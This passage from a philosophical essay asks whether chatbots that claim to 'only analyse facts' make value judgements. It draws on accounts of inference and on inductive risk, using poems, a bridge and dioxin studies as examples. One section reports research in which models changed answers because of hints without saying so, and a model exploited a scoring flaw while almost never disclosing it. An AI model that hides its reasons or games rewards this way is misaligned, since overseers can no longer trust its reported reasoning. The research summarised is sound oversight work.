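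That doesn't mean people can adopt any standard they like. Philippa Foot's *Moral Arguments* (1958) criticises Hare's picture of a person who hears an opponent out and then simply rejects the conclusion. Foot wrote that nobody would describe an argument about the shape of the earth that way. Her criticism applies to poems too. A person who ranked them by how often they used the letter *k* would hardly be judging poetry. But critics can still disagree about whether metre or imagery matters more, since both are recognisable merits.

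### Judging by a standard without endorsing it

People often say what someone ought to do by a standard that they, the speakers, don't share. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called these detached statements. In his example, a meat-eater warns a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. The meat-eater speaks from the vegetarian's point of view without adopting it. A lawyer does something similar when she tells a client what he must do under a law she considers unjust.

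In 1952, R. M. Hare described a related "inverted commas" use of evaluative words. A speaker who calls a poem "good" in this sense means that certain other people call it good. The anthropologist speaks this way about promising. A detached statement is instead about what the standard requires, which the people who use it may get wrong. Suppose a jury adds up its marks incorrectly and gives the prize to poem A, although its scoring rules favour poem B. It is then true that A is the "better" poem, meaning the one the jury calls better, but false that A is better by the jury's rules.

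"B is better by this rubric" is a factual claim if the rubric and scores are fixed. Anyone can check it, including someone who thinks the rubric is silly. "B is better" is a different claim, and a speaker who bases it on the rubric must also endorse the rubric.

In conversation, though, speakers often leave out the words "by this rubric". If a user gives a chatbot a rubric and asks which poem is better, the reply "B" is probably a detached statement. Without a rubric, the same reply could express the chatbot's own judgement.

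### Two poems and a rubric

Suppose the editor scores her two poems out of ten for metre and imagery. Poem A gets 8 for metre and 5 for imagery, while poem B gets 6 and 7. If metre counts for 0.4 of the total and imagery for 0.6, A's total is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2 and B's is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.6, so B wins. If she reverses the weights, A wins by 6.8 to 6.4.

If metre has weight *w* and imagery has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 5 + 3*w* and B's is 7 − *w*. They tie at 6.5 when *w* is 0.5, and A wins whenever *w* is higher. The poems and their scores are the same whatever *w* is, so the scores alone do not entail that either poem is better. This is much like one of Russell's shifts, with the weights in place of the superb worlds.

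The scores do entail some sentences that sound evaluative, such as "if metre deserves more weight than imagery, A is better by a weighted total of these scores". A chatbot can say this without favouring either poem, just as Prior could derive his sentence about tea and New Zealanders without endorsing harm to anyone. Many cautious chatbot replies have this form. The chatbot states which answer goes with which priority and leaves the user to choose the priority.

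Suppose that a third poem scores 9 for metre and 8 for imagery. It beats both of the others whatever share of the total each quality gets, but this ranking still depends on the judgement that regular metre and strong imagery both count in a poem's favour. A reader who finds regular metre monotonous might subtract the metre score from the imagery score, which gives B a total of 1 and the third poem −1.

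Multiplying and adding the scores is computation, which a pocket calculator can do without preferring either poem. The evaluation lies in choosing the weights, and partly in the scores. A program could award points for metre by counting the lines that keep to a pattern, but somebody must judge that poem A's imagery deserves 5 rather than 7. (Critics also dispute whether any set of rules can settle how good a poem is.)

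Judging a bridge safe enough to reopen requires a premise about how much risk is acceptable, as well as the engineer's figures.

### Where a machine's standard comes from

A rubric's weights differ from the weights of a neural network. A chatbot can favour imagery even if no 0.6 weight for imagery is written down anywhere.

The most visible source of a standard is the user, who may ask the chatbot to give imagery 60 per cent of the weight. A standard can also come from the system prompt, where a company that runs a poetry competition could put scoring rules that entrants might never see. In both cases, someone with access to the instruction can test its influence by reversing the weights. If the verdict then changes from B to A, it depended on the instruction.

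Training can give a model a standard that nobody wrote down as a rule. If most of the poetry reviews and essays in the pretraining text praise fresh imagery and mock predictable rhymes, a network trained to predict that text may come to favour poems like B. Human ratings can strengthen or weaken this preference. When raters prefer replies that admire imagery, post-training makes such replies more likely, even if no rater has thought about how to weigh imagery against metre. Researchers who have the model from before and after post-training can compare the two versions' verdicts, though this does not always reveal which ratings caused a change.

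A machine can also give a verdict without applying any standard. If a model choosing between A and B gives them nearly equal probabilities, sampling alone may decide its answer. If it picks B, it can still write a fluent paragraph about B's imagery afterwards, but the evaluative premise in that paragraph need not have played any part in the choice.

When a chatbot says "B is better" and nobody has given it a rubric, the gap between facts and values supports only the conclusion that the chatbot either relied on some evaluative standard or did not derive the verdict from the facts it cites. Either way, "I only analysed the facts" is not a full account of the answer.

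It is harder to say whether a standard that a machine picked up in training is its own. The standard came from other people's writing and ratings, but if that disqualified it, most human standards would be disqualified too. A girl whose grandmother recited ballads to her every evening may care about metre for the rest of her life. She chose neither the ballads nor their effect on her, yet if she prefers poem A as an adult, people would still call the preference hers.

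Training differs from upbringing in some ways. A company can train a model to have the manner it wants to sell and train the next version differently, while parents have much less control over how a child turns out. The girl can also find out later where her taste came from, read other kinds of poetry and change her mind for good. A chatbot may argue against its usual preference when a user asks it to, but its weights stay the same, so the preference may well return in the next conversation.

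These differences may matter to what makes a standard one's own, but the fact that it came from outside cannot settle whether it is. An exam marker and a critic, for example, may both have learned from the same teacher to give imagery more weight than metre. If the exam board reverses the weights, the marker will follow the new scheme, while the critic may complain to the board.

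## Computing a result and drawing an inference

An exam marker who adds up a poem's scores moves from premises to a conclusion, and a spreadsheet given the same scores produces the same total. A chatbot that says it only analyses facts claims to reach conclusions in the same way, without adding any judgement of its own. Whether that is possible depends on what reaching a conclusion involves.

Implication is a relation between claims, and it holds whether or not anyone notices it. For example, "391 equals 17 × 23" implies "391 is not prime". The digits of a 600-digit number determine its prime factors, though nobody could infer the factors just by looking at the number. Computation is a process that turns symbols into other symbols by fixed steps. A calculator that divides 391 by 17 and displays 23 has computed something, even if nobody reads the display.

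Inference is arriving at a conclusion on the basis of premises. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes it as a movement of thought, in which someone starts with certain beliefs and ends up adding one, dropping one or changing how confident she is. The standard example comes from Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012). A man wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. (Engineers also use "inference" for running a trained network, but this technical use leaves open whether the network infers anything in the ordinary sense.)

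A rule can explain what a device does without being the device's reason for doing it. *Blind Rule-Following* (Boghossian, 2012) discusses a person who answers every urgent email at once. If he does so because he accepts a rule about urgent emails, the rule is his reason. If a malicious scientist has programmed his brain to make him reply, he is not following the rule, though perhaps his brain is. A calculator resembles the second case, because its programming explains the sums it gives but it does not act for reasons.

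### Carroll's regress

It is tempting to think that a person infers by knowing the premises and also knowing the rule that leads from them to the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed what is wrong with this. Achilles writes down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid, which amount to this:

- (A) If two lengths both match a third, they match one another.
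- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both match a third length.
- (Z) Those two sides match one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore asks him to accept a further claim, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too, but asks why he must accept Z if he accepts all three premises. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still adding steps, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one.

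Every time Achilles writes a rule down, it becomes another premise, and the Tortoise still needs a way to get from the longer list to Z. At some point a reasoner has to go from the premises to the conclusion without another premise to justify the step. The British philosopher Peter Winch drew this lesson in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), writing that learning to infer is learning to do something.

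In a computer, too, a file that contains A, B, C and a million further conditionals never produces Z by itself. A program has to act on the file, and the program's steps are not more sentences in it. Any working machine avoids the Tortoise's regress in this sense. A mousetrap does too when a touch on the cheese makes it snap, so avoiding the regress doesn't show that a machine is drawing an inference.

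### The taking condition

Boghossian argues that a person, unlike a mousetrap, can infer because she can take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. He calls this requirement for inference the taking condition. He supports it with the example of a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "but there is so much suffering in the world". The contents of the two thoughts explain why one brings on the other, but the man has not inferred that there is suffering from the fact that he is enjoying himself, and it would be odd to criticise him for weak reasoning.

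Boghossian is interested in the kind of inference that gives a person a reason for a belief, makes the belief open to criticism as well or badly founded, and makes the person responsible for how well she reasoned. "Machine inferences" do not qualify, because we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, but at most the people who design, build or use them. This is a fair description of what people do, but a weak test of whether machines reason, because it depends on how we treat machines rather than on what goes on in them, and starting to blame chatbots would not make them reason.

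The taking condition also threatens to bring back Carroll's regress at two points. The first is where the person comes to take it that the premises support the conclusion. If she infers this, that inference needs a taking of its own, and so on. Boghossian answers that in basic cases she sees that the conclusion follows, without inferring it. The second is where the taking leads her to the conclusion. She now has "P supports Q" along with P, and going from these two to Q looks like another inference. Boghossian compares her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. The intention guides his stroke, and he doesn't have to reason from it.

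Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the player also has to believe that the ball is coming to his left. The intention and the belief together cause the stroke, and that step has the form of an inference, however fast he makes it. If so, the example includes an inference, although it was meant to exclude one.

A simpler objection is that a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to have worked out who is there, but may well lack any idea of one thing supporting another. Boghossian suggests that children grasp something like this idea at about three or four, when they begin to tell appearance from reality. He also suggests that in quick, everyday inferences the taking is tacit, like a practised phone user's grasp of the steps. This doesn't help with the toddler, who is younger. Smithies adds that a tacit belief is not the vivid impression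 that was supposed to stop the first regress. He also denies that responsibility distinguishes inference, since toddlers and dogs act for reasons and we don't hold them responsible for their actions either. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's account, had already concluded that the condition should be dropped.

Smithies grants that reflective adults normally believe that their premises support their conclusions, and that it would be irrational to draw a conclusion while doubting this. It therefore seems better to treat taking as a mark of careful adult reasoning than as a requirement on all inference.

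### A rule in the architecture

*Inferential Transitions*, by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, gives an account of inference that doesn't require the thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion. It starts from thoughts that, like sentences and unlike pictures, have parts in a definite arrangement. A step from one such thought to another is an inference, in their basic sense, if the thinker's mental architecture has a rule whose input the first thought matches and whose output the second matches, both because of their structure, and if nothing else intervenes to cause the step. For example, someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow goes on to think that Bertha is a cow, and would make the same move from "wooden spoon" to "spoon". She doesn't need a further thought that states the rule, so the account avoids the regress that starts when Lewis Carroll's Tortoise asks for the rule to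 be added as a premise.

Their evidence that people infer in this way includes an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012). Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then "p" for a twentieth of a second between masking images, too briefly to notice. The hidden "p" made "q" easier to process, but a hidden "q" did not make "p" easier to process. Mere association between the two would not predict this difference, since the conditional had mentioned both.

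Inference and association also differ in what can change them. If you learn that bananas are really red and that pranksters have been fooling you all your life, you will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it's a banana. Such information doesn't change an association. It fades when one item keeps turning up without the other (extinction), or when experience gives it an opposite emotional charge (counterconditioning).

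On this account, a program that proves theorems could satisfy the structural part of the definition, because programmers can write the rule "from P and 'if P then Q', derive Q" directly into its code. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define inference as a step between mental representations, and their definition does not determine whether the program's symbols are mental representations.

### Applying rules, and which rule it is

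Immanuel Kant noticed a problem like Carroll's a century earlier. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he calls judgement the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. One could write a further rule for telling this, but applying that rule would also take judgement. Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but can't be taught it through rules. A doctor may know every rule in the textbook and still fail to see which one applies to a particular patient.

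For a machine, Kant's argument seems to mean that no program can consist only of rules for applying rules. That is true, but no program does, because at the lowest level the circuits respond to voltages without needing a further rule. The argument is harder to answer in cases such as deciding whether a hairline mark counts as a crack, where engineers cannot write out everything they go by. But Kant himself thought that examples sharpen judgement, and a neural network learns from examples to sort photographs of concrete, without anyone writing a rule for cracks. His argument shows that explicit rules are not enough, but not that only people can supply what is missing.

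In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raises a problem about which rule someone is following. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. By that rule you should now say 5. All your past sums fit both functions, and the sceptic can reinterpret any instruction you once gave yourself, such as "count the two heaps together", in the same way.

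Kripke argued that this problem applies to machines too, even though we can inspect their workings. A real machine is finite and sometimes breaks down. For example, an eight-digit calculator shows an error when someone enters 99,999,999 + 1. Either it is adding and has run out of room, or it is flawlessly computing a different function that stops at eight digits. The wiring is the same on both descriptions, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the machine is supposed to do.

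One reply is that the calculator adds because its designer intended it to. Crispin Wright has defended a similar answer for people, that they can form intentions with a general content that covers cases they have never met. Boghossian thinks this meets Kripke's challenge but cannot be a complete account, because following a rule cannot ultimately consist in having an intention or any other state with a content. The appeal to a designer also helps little with language models, since nobody wrote an addition program for them.

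Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply instead that a failure is a performance error if it comes from another system's interference or from a lower level, such as a memory limit or a blow to the head. On this view, the calculator that goes wrong at eight digits has run out of room, but it is still adding. They accept that some indeterminacy may remain. Kripke would ask what makes one way of working the normal one, and it isn't clear that they can answer without already assuming which rule the system is following. Still, his problem is as serious for a schoolchild as for a calculator, so it cannot be what separates human reasoning from computation.

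### Applying the accounts to language models

Some philosophers think it obvious that language models infer. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) asked ChatGPT what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. Its answer was that the table would tilt and gravity would pull the roll towards the lower side. He argues that a model cannot have memorised an answer to every such question, so it must be drawing conclusions.

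Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, warn against moving this quickly from what a system can do to what it does as a thinker. Seeing depth requires something like inference from the flat image on the retina, but the visual system does it, and nobody says that the person inferred how far away a chair is. They first use the rival accounts of inference to answer Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who had argued that language models don't think because thinkers are by and large rational and the models would not be. The accounts all allow for bad inferences. A person can wrongly take premises to support a conclusion, and an architecture could contain a bad rule. Inferences can also go wrong on Cameron Buckner's much looser account, which counts recognising a situation by its similarity to past ones. A lioness who has learned that she can safely attack a giraffe stuck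 in sand may misjudge the depth of the sand and get kicked. Since all three accounts count such mistakes as inferences, a very irrational machine would still be a thinker.

Gottlieb and his co-authors then ask what kind of thinking a language model does, if it thinks at all, and answer that it only associates. They get there by asking what can change its transitions from one thought to the next:

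| Way of changing the model | What Gottlieb and colleagues take it to be |
|---|---|
| Further training on text | Extinction: a model that learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" stops once it has read enough text where the words don't occur together |
| Training on human ratings | Counterconditioning: low scores put a model off replying "that's a stupid question" |
| Adjusting the temperature | No direct change to any particular transition, and more like putting electrodes in a brain |
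| Talking to it | Not a rational change, because its weights stay fixed |

The argument depends on the last row. If you tell a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas, it will usually stop treating Baltimore as a Texan city for the rest of the conversation, which looks like responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a consideration can be someone's reason only if they believe it, that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, and that conversation doesn't change the weights. But they count passing judgements as thoughts alongside standing beliefs, and a passing judgement could be in the activations, which change with every message. A person with severe amnesia who can follow an argument for ten minutes before losing it has still inferred something during those minutes.

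Their second line of evidence, which they don't rely on, comes from several studies up to 2024. These suggested that the networks behind language models make limited use of sentence-like structure. If that is right, such models would not infer in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, regardless of what they output about Baltimore.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, takes a more deflationary view and would drop the word "reasoning" altogether. He describes a language model as a Markov process, one in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. Here the state is the text in the model's window, and the model, written κ, assigns a probability κ(*y* | *x*) to each continuation *y* of a text *x*. Suppose *x* states the premises of a valid argument and *y* its conclusion. The model respects the rule behind the argument to within δ if

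κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

for every such pair. If it gives "the streets are wet" a probability of 0.97 after the premises about rain, δ can't be less than 0.03. A companion measure, ε, limits how much the probabilities may shift when someone rewords the premises without changing their logic. For Højer, what people call a model's reasoning is the degree to which patterns in its training text happen to keep these numbers small. He recommends calling it "inference" in the statistician's sense, which means little more than prediction from data.

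The two measures are useful because they would let researchers compare how far different models depart from logic. The Markov description doesn't rule out a logical mechanism, because it leaves open what produces the probabilities. A theorem prover on a computer with finite memory is also a Markov process, with every probability equal to 0 or 1, and it obeys logic perfectly. Højer is right that training to predict text doesn't guarantee a logical mechanism, and he cites models that failed simple tests. However, his cases come from papers of 2024 and 2025, and even then the failures showed only that the models were unreliable, which people are as well.

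### What happens inside, and what the model writes

Researchers have to look inside a model to learn which mechanism it uses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found that one path estimated the sum at around 92, while a parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together the paths gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

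Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Claude presumably learned to add from one part of its training and to explain addition from another, the many textbooks that describe carrying. This mismatch alone doesn't show that Claude failed to draw an inference. Some people add 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, but may repeat what their teacher told them if a child asks how they did it. The path that computes the last digit also resembles a general rule, since the researchers found parts of it active in quite different texts, such as citations where the model had to work out a journal's year. Following Kripke, one could ask whether a model that adds this way and makes mistakes on long numbers is adding badly or following a different rule correctly.

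Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model reads it back as it goes on, but it need not contain everything that did. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

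The researchers also trained a model in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

Later results are less bleak, partly because they cover other situations. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues gave models no hints. They asked pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, then looked for cases where a model consistently gave both the same answer and argued plausibly for each. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13 per cent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning on 0.04 per cent. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reused Chen's design with hints too complicated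 for models to use without working them out in writing. The reasoning nearly always showed that the model was using the hint. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that models that reason at greater length are generally easier to monitor.

These results are consistent if a model uses written reasoning like scrap paper. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, those steps show how the model solved it. A professor's suggestion requires no such steps, so it can change the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

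People also tend to leave out nudges when they explain their choices. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

### A dilemma for the disclaimer

The claim that a chatbot analyses facts without judging seems to fail whether or not the chatbot draws inferences. If inferring requires taking premises to support a conclusion, a machine that infers is already judging that one thing is a good reason for another. If the machine takes nothing to support anything, it does not analyse facts as people do.

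A machine that inferred in Boghossian's sense would hold judgements about what supports what. On his account, a person who infers takes her premises to support her conclusion. He says that these takings resemble beliefs but are not beliefs, and that the basic ones come from intuition, so one might deny that they are judgements. Perhaps premises can seem to support a conclusion without the person judging that they do, just as a straight stick in water can look bent to someone who judges that it is straight. But a person who only has this impression hasn't inferred anything yet. She infers when she relies on it and accepts the conclusion, and by then she has committed herself to the premises supporting it. This holds even when she rejects a premise. A student who supposes that 391 is prime in order to refute it still commits herself to each step of the reasoning.

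A machine that judges 391 not to be prime because it equals 17 × 23 has no more of an opinion than a mathematician who judges the same. With the bridge, however, one engineer may accept three steel samples as enough to establish the strength of the whole support, while an equally competent colleague thinks three are too few. A chatbot that sided with the first engineer would have an opinion about the evidence, although the question is one of fact. It might still have no view about which of two poems is better. The first half of the dilemma therefore refutes the claim "I make no judgements" but not "I have no opinions about poetry".

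The second half assumes that people who analyse facts take their premises to support their conclusions. Often they do, when they check a proof or write a report. But if the toddler at the door infers without taking, and if adults draw conclusions from words they never noticed seeing, then a machine that takes nothing to support anything could still resemble people in much of their thinking. Only those who accept the taking condition for all inference can use the second half as it stands, and the case for the condition is not strong enough for that. What a machine of this kind would lack is the part of analysis in which a person asks whether her reasons are good ones and changes her mind if they aren't. (Joseph Weizenbaum and Brian Cantwell Smith put the difference between calculation and judgement deeper than this, in what a judge cares about.)

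A chatbot can produce text that reads like such self-criticism, but Chen's results are a reason not to accept it as a record of what happened. Experiments can provide better evidence than the model's own account. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Researchers can also change a model's activations, which sometimes alters its stated reasons. Such tests matter little for 391, because anyone can multiply 17 by 23. For the bridge, the city could at least change one of the engineer's measurements, ask again, and see whether the chatbot's answer changes.

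## Value judgements inside factual analysis

If the city changes one of the engineer's measurements and the chatbot's answer changes accordingly, the chatbot is at least using the evidence. But its answer about reopening the bridge may also depend on how bad a mistake would be, which no instrument measures. Many philosophers of science think that people who draw conclusions from uncertain evidence make this kind of value judgement, whether or not they notice. If these philosophers are right, a chatbot that answers "yes, reopen it" has either made a value judgement itself or relied on one that someone else made.

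### Rudner's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from the American philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Others had pointed out that scientists choose their topics for moral reasons and bring their prejudices to work. Rudner thought this showed little, because the choice of a topic comes before the research and a good scientist tries to keep prejudice out. His own argument is about something scientists do in the research itself:

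1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner points out that we want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison, but would accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

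Suppose the engineer estimates a 0.002 chance that the bridge will collapse if it reopens. Suppose also that keeping it closed costs the city 10 units in longer journeys and lost trade. The expected cost of reopening is the chance of a collapse multiplied by the cost of a collapse.

| Cost of a collapse | Expected cost of reopening | Cost of staying closed | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 | 10 | Keep it closed |
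| 2,000 | 0.002 × 2,000 = 4 | 10 | Reopen it |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but the verdicts are opposite. If a collapse costs *C*, the city should reopen the bridge only when the chance of collapse is below 10/*C*. That limit is 0.001 in the first row and 0.005 in the second, and the engineer's 0.002 falls between them. Most of *C* is the value of the lives a collapse would endanger, so more tests on the steel won't determine it. On these figures, a chatbot that advises keeping the bridge closed is answering as if a collapse cost more than 5,000 units, even if nothing inside it corresponds to that number.

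A machine can apply a judgement of this kind without having made it. Manufacturers set smoke alarms to go off at a low level of smoke because they judge a missed fire to be much worse than a false alarm over burnt toast. An alarm applies that judgement whenever it sounds, though nobody thinks the alarm itself cares about fires.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejects Rudner's first premise. He argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a monkey. The evidence might be strong enough to justify inoculating the monkey but not the child. If the laboratory only accepts or rejects the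 batch, it will serve one of them badly, but if it reports a probability, each can weigh the risk separately. In the same way, the engineer can report a probability of 0.002 and let the city decide how bad a collapse would be.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.002 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.002, and that accepting hypotheses takes value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. Another was that his view does not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving the probability that they are true.

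Jeffrey seems to be right that there is no automatic regress. Someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without first accepting a claim about how confident she is. But the engineer's estimate could be poor, and she has to decide when it is good enough to hand over. Whether she should test three more samples of steel first depends partly on what is at stake. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that estimating the uncertainty therefore only pushes the value judgement back a level. She adds that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics never addressed this problem, which is slightly unfair to Jeffrey.

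Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, defends a division of labour like Jeffrey's. He argues that Rudner uses "scientist" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a scientist reports how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis and needs no ethics to do it. She faces ethical questions as a member of society, when she advises people who will act on her results. Norton also points out that most hypotheses have no foreseeable human consequences. For example, Niels Bohr could hardly have adjusted his standards for his 1913 model of the atom to allow for nuclear weapons.

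This is a good reason to doubt that every scientific conclusion contains a moral judgement. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that tells a city to reopen a bridge, because the chatbot is giving advice that the city will act on. The dispute about advice also continues. When Brian MacGillivray defended value-free risk assessment, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) replied in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

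### A machine that can report a probability

Language models might seem ideal for Jeffrey's role, because probabilities are what they produce. Their pretraining even rewards accurate ones. Suppose a word follows a certain phrase with frequency *q*, and the model gives it probability *p*. Counting every other word as a miss, the average penalty is at least

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

and this is lowest when *p* = *q*. The model gains nothing by exaggerating, and the formula contains no term for the harm that a wrong prediction might do.

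If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after "Is the bridge safe?", that may only reflect how often people write "yes" after such questions, not the chance that the bridge is safe. For the number to be useful, the model has to be calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but that post-training made its calibration considerably worse. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the confidence post-trained models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

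A machine's calibration on exam questions is weak evidence of its calibration on rare disasters. Among 500 bridges like this one, we would expect one collapse if the true chance were 0.002 and two if it were 0.004. Counting collapses could not reliably show which chance was right, yet with a collapse cost of 4,000, reopening the bridge is the better choice at 0.002 and keeping it closed is better at 0.004. The city would therefore have to examine how the machine reached its figure.

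Most people want a sentence from a chatbot rather than a figure, and the word "safe" evaluates as well as describes. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, by Steele, defends Rudner's conclusion partly by considering how advisers must communicate their results. An engineer who has to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" must round 0.002 to a phrase, and she may reasonably choose the one that would do less harm if the reader took it too literally. A chatbot can avoid some of this by giving the number and the cost at which the answer changes, such as "reopen if a collapse would cost less than 5,000 units". It then doesn't have to judge how much a collapse would cost, although its reply still depends on how the engineer obtained her number.

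### Choices made before there is a number

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas argues that inductive risk enters long before anyone accepts a conclusion. Her main example is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer.

Researchers first choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals must be to count as an effect. For any given experiment, a stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation, while missed effects leave the public exposed to harm. Using more animals reduces both errors, but a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

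The data can require judgement too. In a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, groups of 50 female rats received one of three daily doses of dioxin, and pathologists examined slides of their livers for tumours. Another pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists could not agree and settled cases by majority vote. The 1990 results helped persuade Maine to relax its rules. Hiding which slides came from dosed rats would normally prevent bias, but at the two higher doses other liver damage revealed which rats had been dosed.

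Rats given the lowest dose of dioxin did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. The researchers could interpret this to mean that there is a threshold below which dioxin is harmless, or that 50 rats are too few to reveal one extra cancer in every hundred. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

Douglas argues that the proper role of values is in deciding which mistake to risk when the evidence leaves a case open, and that they should not count as evidence. A pathologist's wish for stricter rules, for example, does not justify her in seeing a tumour. In the bridge example, the fact that a collapse would kill more people is a reason to demand a lower chance of collapse, but it does not make a collapse more likely.

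Her examples weaken Jeffrey's reply. By the time an engineer reports 0.002, someone has decided which hairline marks count as cracks, and the city can't undo that decision by deciding for itself how bad a collapse would be. A chatbot that classifies photographs of the concrete applies a similar boundary, probably learned from people's labels.

### Values that serve truth

Scientists also prefer some theories to others for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* describes the usual explanation, which is that the data never single out one theory, so people use criteria such as simplicity to choose among those that fit. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five criteria: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers often call them epistemic values because they are supposed to serve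 knowledge.

Kuhn argues that these criteria are vague and can conflict. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred system was not at first more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one, and it was less consistent with the physics of the time. Whether it was simpler depended on how simplicity was measured. It needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the planets' general motion, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

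This resembles the editor's problem of weighing metre against imagery. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a more serious difficulty raised by Samir Okasha, who applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to the choice between theories. If each criterion only ranks the theories, no method that meets certain plausible conditions can combine those rankings into an overall one. Scores that show how much better one theory is, like the editor's marks out of ten, can avoid this result, but then somebody has to decide how much accuracy a gain in simplicity is worth.

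Norton objects to calling such criteria values. People pursue values for their own sake and are to some extent free to choose them, he says, whereas scientists use simplicity as a means of getting closer to the truth, and whether it works depends on the world. In machine learning, for example, engineers often add a penalty for complexity when they train a model, and they set the size of the penalty by testing which setting best predicts data they have held back. Even an engineer who loves simplicity will reduce the penalty if the predictions get worse.

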